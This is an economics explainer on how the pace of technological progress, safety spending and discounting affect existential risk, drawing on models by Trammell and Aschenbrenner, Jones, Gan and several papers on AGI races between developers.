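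If $\gamma$ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the value of extra consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to elapsed time. In both cases catastrophe is eventually certain, even though the planner chooses the best policy by its own standards.

### Simulating state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation in which all danger comes from existing technology.

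| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | 0.02 | Yearly discount rate |
| $\gamma$ | 1.5 | Curvature of utility |
| $g$ | 0.02 | Yearly growth rate of technology |
| $A_0$ | 2 | Technology level at the start |
| $\alpha$ | 1 | Response of the hazard to technology |
| $\beta$ | 2 | Response of the hazard to the consumption share |
| $\bar{\delta}$ | 0.00012 | Scale of the hazard |

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year represents the present. The first three values are central estimates from macroeconomics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose $\bar{\delta}$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to give a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year today and to make the curve easy to see on a graph, so the results are an illustration and not a forecast.

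The hazard rises by 2 percent a year until about 25 years from now, when it peaks at nearly 0.18 percent and the planner begins to restrict consumption. In the long run, the consumption share falls by 1.2 percent a year, but technology grows faster, so people's consumption still grows, though by only 0.8 percent a year. The hazard eventually falls by just 0.4 percent a year. More than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, and civilisation's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent.

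The ten-year leap described earlier raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The same leap near the peak would raise it by slightly more than one point, because it would skip ten years of higher hazard.

Expecting faster growth can also lower the hazard before that growth arrives, because it makes the future worth more and gives the planner more reason to protect it now. Greater patience has a similar effect and, with these parameters, a stronger one. Permanently doubling the technology level eventually leaves the hazard about 13 percent lower than it would otherwise be, while halving the discount rate leaves it about 43 percent lower.

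Growing too slowly is still dangerous with a safety policy. If technology grows as a power of elapsed time instead of exponentially, that power must be above 5 in this simulation to keep cumulative risk finite. Otherwise the planner becomes richer, and therefore more careful, too slowly.

In the simulation, the planner unrealistically spends nothing on safety for the first hundred years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner correct this in a variant where the first safety measures are extremely cheap for the protection they give. The planner then spends a little from the start and gradually more while the hazard is still rising. The long-run behaviour is the same.

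### How the planner's response raises the threshold

Now suppose the danger comes from experiments, so $\zeta$ is above zero. Without policy, a faster pace raises cumulative risk if $\zeta$ is above 1. To find the threshold with policy, suppose the planner is already restricting consumption when research briefly speeds up.

The planner still balances the value of extra consumption against the cost of extra risk, but the hazard now includes the pace:

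$$(Ax)^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}\,r^{\zeta}\,x^{\beta}\,v$$

Collecting the powers of $x$ gives

$$x^{\beta+\gamma-1} = \frac{A^{1-\gamma-\alpha}}{\beta\,\bar{\delta}\,v}\;r^{-\zeta}$$

The fraction is nearly constant during the acceleration, because $A$ is the same at any given technology level and a brief change of pace hardly affects the value of the whole future. The consumption share therefore falls in proportion to $r^{-\zeta/(\beta+\gamma-1)}$. Putting this back into the hazard function shows that the hazard rate is proportional to

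$$r^{\theta\zeta}, \qquad \text{where } \theta = \frac{\gamma-1}{\beta+\gamma-1}$$

Since $\theta$ is always between 0 and 1 when $\gamma$ is above 1, the planner's response weakens the effect of pace on the hazard. A faster pace also shortens the time spent on each stretch of technology, as before, so the risk per unit of progress is proportional to $r^{\theta\zeta-1}$. A faster pace lowers it if $\theta\zeta$ is below 1, which is the same as

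$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}$$

This is the main part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Proposition 3. The table gives the threshold for $\beta = 2$ and the planner's response when the pace doubles and $\zeta = 2$.

| Curvature of utility ($\gamma$) | Acceleration lowers risk if $\zeta$ is below | Cut in consumption when the pace doubles | Change in risk per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
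| 1.5 | 5 | 43 percent | 34 percent lower |
| 2 | 3 | 37 percent | 21 percent lower |
| 3 | 2 | 29 percent | none |

In the first row, $\alpha$ is −1, so later units of progress are less dangerous than earlier ones. If the planner did nothing, doubling the pace would quadruple the hazard rate and double the risk per unit of progress. Instead, the planner cuts the consumption share to 57 percent of what it was. Squaring 0.57 gives about 0.33, so the hazard rate rises to 4 × 0.33, or about 1.3, times its earlier value. Each unit of progress takes half as long, so the risk per unit falls to about 66 percent of what it was.

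Few governments would cut their citizens' consumption by 43 percent because research had sped up. But the faster pace is safer here only if society cuts consumption by more than 29 percent, since with any smaller cut the hazard rate more than doubles. The cuts are this large partly because the choice of $\beta = 2$ makes safety expensive.

A higher $\gamma$ lowers the threshold because it makes each further loss of consumption hurt more. When the pace rises, the planner therefore makes only a small cut in consumption. A higher $\gamma$ also makes society turn to safety sooner as it grows richer. The planner still buys a great deal of safety as technology advances, but responds less to a change in pace at any given level of technology.

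Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the condition probably holds, because macroeconomists usually estimate $\gamma$ at 2 or less. Under steady growth, long-term survival in their model requires $\beta > \alpha + \zeta$. If $\alpha$ is at least −1, $\zeta$ must then be below $\beta + 1$, which is the threshold when $\gamma$ is 2. So in that range, any $\zeta$ that gives civilisation a chance of surviving is also low enough for a brief acceleration to help.

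The higher threshold applies only once mitigation has begun. Until then, the planner permits all possible consumption, even with a small acceleration, so the threshold is still 1. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\alpha = -1$, the hazard follows the same path as in the state-risk simulation, so mitigation is still about 25 years away. Briefly going 20 percent faster today would raise the risk per unit of progress by 20 percent, but doing so 30 years from now would lower it by about 10 percent.

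A long acceleration is harder to judge because it can change the value of the future. With state risk alone, faster growth always makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner more reason to be careful. With transition risk, faster growth adds danger immediately but raises consumption only later, so it can make the future less valuable and give the planner less reason to protect it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave open whether a long acceleration raises or lowers the value of the future in this case.

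The same method works when existing technology is dangerous too. Suppose the planner's measures reduce state risk and transition risk by the same proportion, so the hazard rate is $(s + k\,r^{\zeta})\,x^{\beta}$. Holding the value of the future fixed, the safest pace at each technology level becomes

$$r^* = \left(\frac{s}{(\theta\zeta-1)\,k}\right)^{1/\zeta}$$

This is the earlier formula with $\theta\zeta - 1$ in place of $\zeta - 1$. In the earlier example, with $s/k = 2$ and an exponent of 3, the present pace was the safest. Adding a planner with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 3$ makes the safest pace 59 percent faster. If $\gamma$ is 1.5 instead, $\theta\zeta$ is only 0.6 and there is no finite safest pace, even though the hazard from experiments is strongly convex.

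### Does one safety measure protect every experiment?

In the hazard function, giving up a share of consumption reduces the danger of all current experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this exaggerates how much less consumption society must give up for safety when experiments happen together. For example, suppose that $\zeta$ is 1, that $\beta$ is close to 1, and that society wants to halve the risk of two experiments. It must halve its consumption for two periods if the experiments happen one after the other, but for only one period if they happen at the same time.

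Wastewater monitoring fits this assumption, but safety equipment that each laboratory needs for itself does not. To see how much this matters, suppose each experiment needs its own protection, and doubling the spending on an experiment halves its risk. The planner minimises the cost of protecting each experiment plus the expected loss from a catastrophe:

$$h + \frac{c\,r^{\zeta-1}}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the spending per experiment, and $c$ combines the danger of an experiment with the value of the future. The best choice is $h = \sqrt{c\,r^{\zeta-1}}$, which makes the remaining risk of each experiment proportional to $r^{(\zeta-1)/2}$.

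With $\zeta = 2$, doubling the pace raises the risk per experiment by 41 percent, compared with 100 percent if the planner did nothing. With a linear hazard, pace has no effect. Policy weakens the effect of convexity here but does not reverse it, and the threshold stays at 1. (This assumes that protection takes up a small part of society's budget. If the bill were large, a faster pace would leave people poorer, and the planner would spend somewhat less on each experiment.)

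Some protection lasts beyond the experiments it was first meant for. In Gan's model of AI development, for instance, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. A society that has such knowledge can use it this year or in ten years, so it saves no safety research by running all its experiments at once.

The Kuznets curve itself does not depend on shared protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the hazard from state risk still rises and then falls when every unit of consumption needs its own safeguards, each of which fails independently. With the growth rate and curvature used in the simulation, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent, because adding another independent safeguard reduces risk with few resources. The argument that richer societies will become safer is therefore more robust than the argument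 that an acceleration will make experiments safer.

### Governments that spend too little

Real governments do not behave like this planner. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their argument does not rely on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They think longtermism is an unsuitable basis for policy in a democracy, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if doing so placed extreme burdens on people alive now.

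According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the probability of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. That would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation. Even if the United States paid the full amount, each life saved would cost about $1.2 million, well below the cost per life saved that American regulators routinely accept.

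For comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant sacrifice, because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and many efforts that also prevent smaller disasters. The gap is very wide even allowing for these omissions.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same estimate to calculate a rough value for $\beta$. The $400 billion is about 0.06 percent of the world's expected consumption over the decade and would remove at least 5.4 percent of the risk, which implies a $\beta$ above 86. In their simulated economy, spending on safety is worthwhile today if $\beta$ is above roughly 4.5, so if Shulman and Thornley are even approximately right, a planner would already be spending on safety.

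Such a high $\beta$ would also make Proposition 3 much more plausible. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the threshold would be above 170, and the planner could respond to a doubled pace by giving up less than 2 percent of consumption instead of 43 percent. But $\beta$ cannot stay this high much beyond the first, cheapest safety measures. If it did, giving up a tenth of consumption would make the world about 9,000 times safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise say that the calculation does not show whether a constant exponent is reasonable.

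Underspending can leave the threshold unchanged. Suppose governments always give the future a tenth of its proper weight. This replaces $v$ with $v/10$ in the equation for $x$, which changes how much people consume but not how they respond to pace. Once these governments begin to restrict consumption, a brief acceleration lowers risk under the same condition as before.

In the simulation, neglect would delay mitigation by about 80 years, until the hazard was about 0.9 percent a year, and would reduce the chance of survival from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent. If the danger came from experiments instead, the threshold would stay at 1 for those 80 years. Neglect therefore prolongs the period in which a convex hazard is a reason to slow down.

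If a legislature instead fixes the safety budget as a share of the economy and keeps that share whatever the pace of research, $x$ is constant and the threshold is 1, however large the budget. Shulman and Thornley's evidence concerns the level of spending, which determines how dangerous each experiment is. But whether faster research makes each experiment more dangerous depends on how spending changes with the pace.

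### Races between developers

When several firms or countries compete, nobody sets the consumption share for all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a firm's incentive to race into the effect of discounting, the harm its risks impose on others, and the prize for beating its rivals. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also discounts the future, but has no rivals to beat and takes all of society's loss into account.

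Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely if AGI arrives. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

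Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, the firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and more resources make it safer. With more firms than that, they expect AGI to do more harm than good but race anyway, and more resources make it more dangerous. Dziuda explains in an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

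The risk in this model is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, so it is closer to risk per step than to risk per year. In a market with few firms, more resources can make development both faster and safer per step, as it becomes under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner. In a crowded market, more resources make development faster but more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. They also suggest public projects that put safety first. A firm that can credibly promise to go slowly may also persuade its rivals to slow down.

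Proposition 3 assumes that greater danger leads to greater caution, and models of races differ on whether it does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm goes beyond what is currently safe. If the hazard is low, they race and cannot sustain a permanent agreement to hold back. If it is high enough, they do not race forever, so danger does lead to restraint, although restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

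*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner's prize is so large, and the runner-up gets so little, that a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy AI at an expected loss. Well-designed private liability can deter them. Without liability or a similar deterrent, more danger would not produce the response that Proposition 3 requires.

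Competitors can still become rich enough to stop racing, but they may stop far too late. In the draft thesis *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) studies two teams whose use of AI makes everyone richer but adds to the risk of extinction. As both teams grow richer, winning becomes less valuable compared with staying alive, so they eventually stop racing. In one example, a planner would stop once consumption had grown about 55-fold, with a 67 percent chance of survival. The two teams keep going until consumption has grown about a million-fold, and their chance of survival is 25 percent.

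## The growth path that maximises welfare

The safest pace ignores what people gain from progress while civilisation lasts. Economists usually weigh consumption and survival together by looking for the path with the greatest expected discounted welfare:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,S_t\,u(C_t)\,dt$$

Here $S_t$ is the probability that civilisation survives until year $t$, $u(C_t)$ is the utility of that year's consumption, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 2 percent, welfare 100 years from now counts for about 14 percent as much as the same welfare today, and welfare 1,000 years from now counts for about two billionths as much.

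This change of aim can lead a planner to speed up progress, slow it down, or stop it permanently, even though stopping would leave existing technology dangerous forever. To see why, suppose at first that society has no safety policy and people consume everything that technology allows.

### Why a rich society might stop research

In the Russian roulette model of *Life and Growth*, Jones finds that research is worthwhile for a generation approximately as long as

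$$\bar g > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\ell(c), \qquad \text{where } \ell(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the fraction by which successful research raises consumption, and $\pi$ is the probability of disaster. The ratio $\ell(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) puts it at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

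Suppose successful research raises consumption by 2 percent and the probability of disaster is 0.1 percent. Research is then worthwhile until a year of life is worth about 20 years of consumption. Whether and when society reaches that point depends on the curvature of utility, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 2, it happens once consumption has roughly tripled from today.

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the value of life levels off relative to consumption. Research that is worthwhile for a rich generation is then worthwhile for every later one, and if each round of research risks ending civilisation, catastrophe is eventually certain. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the value of life keeps rising relative to consumption, and research eventually stops. This rising value of life also makes a richer planner spend more on safety.

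In the 2010 draft, Jones lets each generation choose its own growth rate, with a hazard proportional to that rate. If $\gamma$ is above 1, growth slows gradually instead of stopping suddenly. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, growth of 10 percent adds 0.01 to the hazard, and consumption starts at 7, where 1 is the level at which life is just worth living. Growth is then 27 percent in the first generation, 12 percent in the second and about 5 percent in the third, and consumption approaches 11.

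The main model in *Life and Growth* has a less drastic result. In it, scientists and workers can produce things that save lives, such as drugs and seat belts, instead of things to consume. With enough curvature, society moves a growing share of scientists and workers into saving lives. This might slow consumption growth from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but consumption never stops growing, and total economic growth does not slow. The complete halt in the simpler model therefore depends partly on its assumption that people can become safer only by giving up research.

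### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a risk of human extinction, and society chooses how long to use it. Jones treats all the growth and danger as happening at once, after which the survivors keep their higher consumption forever.

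Society should stop using AI when $\ell(c)$, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, that ratio is 10, so society should use AI until $\ell(c)$ has risen from 6 to 10.

| Curvature of utility ($\gamma$) | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
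|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use AI at all for any of the three values of $\gamma$. Jones describes the two hazard rates as "completely made up", so the table shows how sensitive the answer is but is not a recommendation for how long to use AI.

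The second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI. If $\gamma$ is 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and only up to 7.1 percent for immediate infinite consumption. The second figure is so low because people today already have six sevenths of the highest utility that consumption can provide, and ordinary growth would eventually supply most of the rest. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

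*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If utility has realistic curvature, the planner may prefer to do without AI that can replace all human labour when society cannot eliminate the risk of extinction. Only unbounded utility overturns this result, and even then the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher consumption does, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when $\gamma$ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when $\gamma$ is 3.

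Caring more about the future can therefore make a planner either more or less cautious. With infinite consumption and $\gamma = 2$, Jones finds that a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not affect mortality, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

These high figures depend on treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this, which could lower the acceptable risk. The 91 percent figure also holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. Even if the same number of people were born every year, Jones shows that a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for AI that doubled their lifespans. But that utilitarian still counts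 the larger population as a benefit.

### The stopping level under a linear hazard

The stopping levels in these models follow from a single formula. Suppose that existing technology is harmless and the hazard rate is $\bar\delta$ times the growth rate of technology. If society stops at level $A$, the rest of its future is worth $u(A)/\rho$. Raising $A$ by another 1 percent first would increase that value by $0.01\,A\,u'(A)/\rho$, but it would carry a risk of $0.01\,\bar\delta$ of losing all of $u(A)/\rho$. At the best stopping level, $\hat A$, the expected gain and loss are equal:

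$$\hat A\,u'(\hat A) = \bar\delta\,u(\hat A)$$

Substituting the utility function with $\gamma$ above 1 gives

$$\hat A^{1-\gamma} = \bar\delta\;\frac{1-\hat A^{1-\gamma}}{\gamma-1}$$

and therefore

$$\hat A = \left(\frac{\bar\delta+\gamma-1}{\bar\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma-1}}$$

Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive this formula in the appendix to their 2024 paper. The stopping rule in *The A.I. Dilemma* gives the same level if $\bar\delta$ is the yearly hazard divided by the yearly growth rate.

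The table uses $\bar\delta = 0.01$, so each 1 percent of growth carries a risk of 0.01 percent. Today's level is the one at which a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| Curvature of utility ($\gamma$) | Today's level | Stopping level | Years until the halt at 2 percent growth | Cumulative risk on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 | 2,601 | 255 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 7 | 101 | 133 | 0.03 |
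| 3 | 3.6 | 14 | 68 | 0.01 |

The discount rate does not appear in the formula. Stopping earlier would permanently lower consumption and a catastrophe would permanently end it, so discounting reduces both losses by the same proportion. In this case, the planner stops growth because additional consumption has lost most of its value, not because of impatience.

The pace of progress does not affect the stopping level $\hat A$ either. With a linear hazard, total risk is the same at any pace, so a planner who discounts the future would want to reach $\hat A$ as quickly as possible and then stop permanently.

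### Why the halt depends on exact linearity

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, without a safety policy, a permanent halt is optimal only if the pace exponent $\zeta$ is exactly 1. Suppose society is about to stop at level $A$ and the hazard is $\bar\delta A^{\alpha} r^{\zeta}$. Advancing at pace $r$ for a short time brings a benefit proportional to $r$ and a danger proportional to $r^{\zeta}$. If $\zeta$ is above 1, the danger shrinks faster than the benefit as the pace falls, so progress is always worthwhile if it is slow enough.

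The best pace maximises the benefit minus the expected loss, so at that pace

$$u'(A) = \zeta\,\bar\delta A^{\alpha}\,r^{\zeta-1}\,u(A)$$

Substituting the utility function and solving for the pace gives

$$r_W = \left(\frac{\gamma-1}{\zeta\,\bar\delta}\cdot\frac{A^{-(\alpha+\gamma)}}{1-A^{1-\gamma}}\right)^{\frac{1}{\zeta-1}}$$

(The printed formula in the appendix omits the $\zeta$ in the denominator, although the preceding line includes it.) The best pace is positive at every level of technology. This rules out a path on which technology gradually levels off, because the best pace would still be above zero at the level technology was approaching.

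Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and the hazard is $0.5\,g^2$, where $g$ is the growth rate. At 2 percent growth, this equals the linear hazard with $\bar\delta = 0.01$. At level 101, where growth should stop under the linear hazard, the formula gives growth of about 1 percent a year. Growth then slows as society gets richer but never stops. All the experiments after level 101 add only about 0.005 in total to cumulative risk.

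The formula assumes that progress stops again after the short advance. If society intends to keep growing, the best pace is somewhat slower, since it would reach the higher level soon anyway.

When the exponent is only slightly above 1, growing may differ little in practice from stopping. With an exponent of 1.1 and the same danger at 2 percent growth, the formula gives growth of about 0.8 percent a year at level 101. Once technology has doubled again, the formula gives less than a thousandth of a percent a year, which is too slow for anyone alive to notice.

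If $\zeta$ is below 1, a sudden jump in technology is almost free of risk and so always better than stopping. A larger jump is better than a smaller one, so there is no best continuous path.

Research costs could limit the size of the jump only if they rise steeply enough with the pace of research. Otherwise the planner would do best to alternate between sprints and pauses. Suppose $\zeta$ is 0.5 and running one experiment a year carries a hazard of 1 percent a year. Running two experiments over two years at a steady pace adds 0.02 to cumulative risk. Running both in the first year and then pausing adds 0.014, and running both in the first six months adds 0.01. If each experiment costs the same at any pace, sprinting reduces risk without raising research costs.

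Shorter and more frequent sprints keep technology closer to a steady path, so the planner would like to switch ever more rapidly, which economists call "chattering". Real laboratories could not switch that quickly because they need time to hire staff and build equipment.

A safety policy that protects every experiment at once moves the threshold for $\zeta$ from 1 to $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$, as derived earlier. If $\zeta$ is below this threshold, sufficiently fast progress is always better than stopping, and if it is above, the best pace is finite but greater than zero.

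With this kind of policy, even a linear hazard no longer justifies a halt, because the planner can cut consumption drastically during a short burst of research. A halt is also not optimal if $\zeta$ is exactly on the dividing line. In that case, the planner may want unlimited speed while technology is at a low level and slow growth once it is high. Without shared protection, the dividing line stays at 1 and a linear hazard can still justify a halt.

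### Adding state risk

So far we have assumed that a society is perfectly safe once it stops advancing. If existing technology instead carries a constant hazard $s$, the future after a halt is worth $u(A)/(\rho+s)$. The sum $\rho+s$ cancels out of the stopping condition just as $\rho$ did before, so the stopping level does not change.

Constant state risk works like extra discounting because it makes every future year less likely to happen. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows this for families that care about their descendants. New births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If the population is constant and people have no other reason to discount the future, the discount rate equals the extinction hazard. The paper concludes that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction have less incentive to invest in preventing it. This applies best to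 a danger that nobody can reduce, because that danger lowers the value of protection against all the others.

Progress may also reduce state risk. If the hazard is $s(A)$, the value of the future after a halt is $u(A)/(\rho+s(A))$, and the stopping condition becomes

$$\frac{\hat A\,u'(\hat A)}{u(\hat A)} + \frac{-\hat A\,s'(\hat A)}{\rho+s(\hat A)} = \bar\delta$$

The second term is the benefit of greater safety. If state risk falls as technology advances, this term is positive and the planner stops at a higher level of technology. If state risk rises, it is negative and the planner stops at a lower level.

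Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, $\bar\delta$ is 0.01, and state risk is 0.1 percent a year today and inversely proportional to the technology level.

| Discount rate | Stopping level with constant state risk | Stopping level with falling state risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 101 | 136 |
| 1 percent | 101 | 170 |
| 0.1 percent | 101 | about 790 |

The discount rate now matters a great deal because progress brings two benefits with different timing. Higher consumption begins immediately, while most of the benefit of a lower hazard comes from surviving into the distant future. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the planner stops progress when the hazard is about 0.005 percent a year. A society that stays at that hazard can expect to last around 19,000 years, but catastrophe is eventually certain. With no discounting, the planner would never stop progress.

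### Where the planner and the risk-minimiser part

Suppose civilisation faces a state hazard of 0.01 percent a year and could remove it permanently with one last experiment that carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Someone who wanted only to minimise cumulative risk would run the experiment, because it offers a 99 percent chance of surviving indefinitely and stopping offers no chance of that.

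A planner with a discount rate of 2 percent would refuse the experiment, even though this planner also values survival. If a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 1, stopping is worth 1/0.0201, or about 49.8, and the experiment is worth 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. Removing the hazard raises the value of the future by only about half a percent, because the planner gives little weight to the centuries in which the catastrophe would probably happen. The experiment is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 1 percent.

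With a convex hazard, the planner never stops growth but may eventually choose a rate slower than the safest one. In the earlier example with a hazard of $0.001/A + 1.25\,g^2$, where $A$ is 1 today, the safest growth rate starts at 2.8 percent a year. For a planner with $\gamma = 2$ and a discount rate of 2 percent, the best growth rate starts at roughly 3.6 percent, because people still gain a lot from higher consumption. The planner's rate falls below the safest rate once technology has roughly tripled. When technology is a hundred times today's level, the safest rate is about 0.3 percent a year and the planner's is about 0.07 percent.

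On the planner's path, technology eventually rises by about the same amount each year, which is too slow to keep cumulative state risk finite. Catastrophe is therefore certain in the long run, whereas the safest path gives an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. But civilisation still has roughly an 80 percent chance of lasting a million years on the planner's path, so the choice between the two paths depends mostly on how much weight to give to what happens after that.

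## Reasons to slow down that do not need a convex hazard

The analysis so far assumes that a technology level reached at a given pace, under a given safety policy, is equally dangerous whether civilisation reaches it in 2040 or 2140. The conclusion that faster progress reduces state risk depends on this assumption, which may be wrong. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and some harms take years to show, however quickly laboratories work. Slower progress can then be safer even if the hazard from experiments is linear, or if experiments are harmless.

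### Safeguards that improve with the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which all the danger comes from existing technology, so faster progress ought to help. The hazard rate is

$$\frac{A}{(1+t)^2}, \qquad \text{with } A = (1+t)^k$$

More advanced technology is always more dangerous here. Dividing by $(1+t)^2$ represents policies and tools that get better every year, whatever happens to technology. The exponent $k$ sets how fast technology advances, and $k = 0$ means that it has stopped. Cumulative risk is

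$$X = \int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

if $k$ is below 1, and infinite otherwise. If technology stands still, $X$ is 1 and the probability of survival is about 37 percent. If $k$ is 0.5, $X$ is 2 and survival falls to 14 percent. If $k$ is 1.5, civilisation has no chance of surviving indefinitely.

The earlier argument for speed relied on each technology level having a fixed hazard, $s(A)$, so passing through a level faster was always safer. In this example, the hazard at a level depends on when civilisation reaches it. With $k = 0.5$, technology reaches level 4 after 15 years, when the hazard rate is about 0.016. With $k = 1.5$, it reaches level 4 after a year and a half, when the hazard rate is 0.63. Civilisation then passes through the level about 19 times as quickly, but the hazard rate is 40 times as high, so passing through is riskier.

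The example also undermines the argument that the safest pace must be above zero, which relied on state risk accumulating without limit once progress stops. Here the civilisation that stops has the best chance of the three, because its existing technology keeps getting safer by itself. But if the safeguards could never bring the hazard below some small fixed amount, stopping would again make catastrophe certain.

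To see when a pause pays, suppose civilisation waits for one year at its present technology level. The cost is one more year of today's state hazard, $s$. In return, it reaches every later level a year later, with safeguards that have had another year to improve. If the extra year lowers all later hazard by a fraction $m$, it saves $mX$, where $X$ is the cumulative risk still ahead. The pause lowers total risk if

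$$mX > s$$

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation of state risk, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and the remaining cumulative risk is about 0.43. A one-year pause would therefore reduce risk if it made every later technology level more than about 0.23 percent less dangerous. This may be harder than it sounds, because most of the danger in the simulation is more than 25 years away and the benefit of the extra year must last until then. For example, a law that takes five years to pass and then stays the same will protect people equally well in 2060 with or without a pause today.

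### Speeding up protection

A government that can influence safeguards directly may not need to slow anything down. The table gives the probability of surviving indefinitely under the original hazard function and two variations. In the first, safeguards improve faster with time. In the second, they also improve with technology, by enough that more advanced technology makes the world safer at any given date.

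| Technology growth | Original: $A(1+t)^{-2}$ | Faster safeguards: $A(1+t)^{-3}$ | Technology also protects: $A^{-1/2}(1+t)^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($k = 0$) | 37 percent | 61 percent | 37 percent |
| Slow ($k = 0.5$) | 14 percent | 51 percent | 45 percent |
| Fast ($k = 1.5$) | 0 | 14 percent | 56 percent |

With slow growth, better safeguards raise the chance of survival from 14 to 51 percent, while halting technology would raise it only to 37 percent. One way to improve safeguards is to steer research towards vaccines and away from dangerous pathogens. An overall slowdown would delay the vaccines too.

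*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes a similar distinction, describing a shift towards safety as directing effort to goals other than faster science. Science may still slow somewhat as a side effect, since scientists who move to safety work leave other research behind.

The case in the last column reverses the advice to slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise this possibility in their December 2025 revision, where faster arrival of technological solutions is one of two ways development can indirectly lower risk. Whether an overall acceleration helps therefore depends on how much of our protection comes from technology that would also speed up, and how much from things that take the same number of years regardless.

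### Gan's model of safety research

In the model of AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan gives a specific reason why protection might grow with time. An AI laboratory divides its compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that run them, between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, written $Q$ here, that makes every later model safer:

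$$\text{hazard rate} = \left[s(A) + k(A)\,r\right]e^{-Q}$$

The hazard from building new models is proportional to the pace $r$, so it is linear. Adding 0.69 to $Q$ halves both kinds of hazard from then on.

Without safety knowledge, $Q$ is zero, and Gan's accounting equation is the earlier sum of state and transition risk with a pace exponent of 1. If $A$ runs from 0 to 1 over the period in question, cumulative risk is

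$$X = \int_0^1 \frac{s(A)}{r(A)}\,dA + \int_0^1 k(A)\,dA$$

Slower progress raises only the first integral, so if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can only increase the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's simulations, a rule that limits the compute for building stronger models extends development from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

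If safety research works, a laboratory that takes longer reaches each level of capability with more knowledge. This lowers both integrals, and the reduction can outweigh the extra months of exposure.

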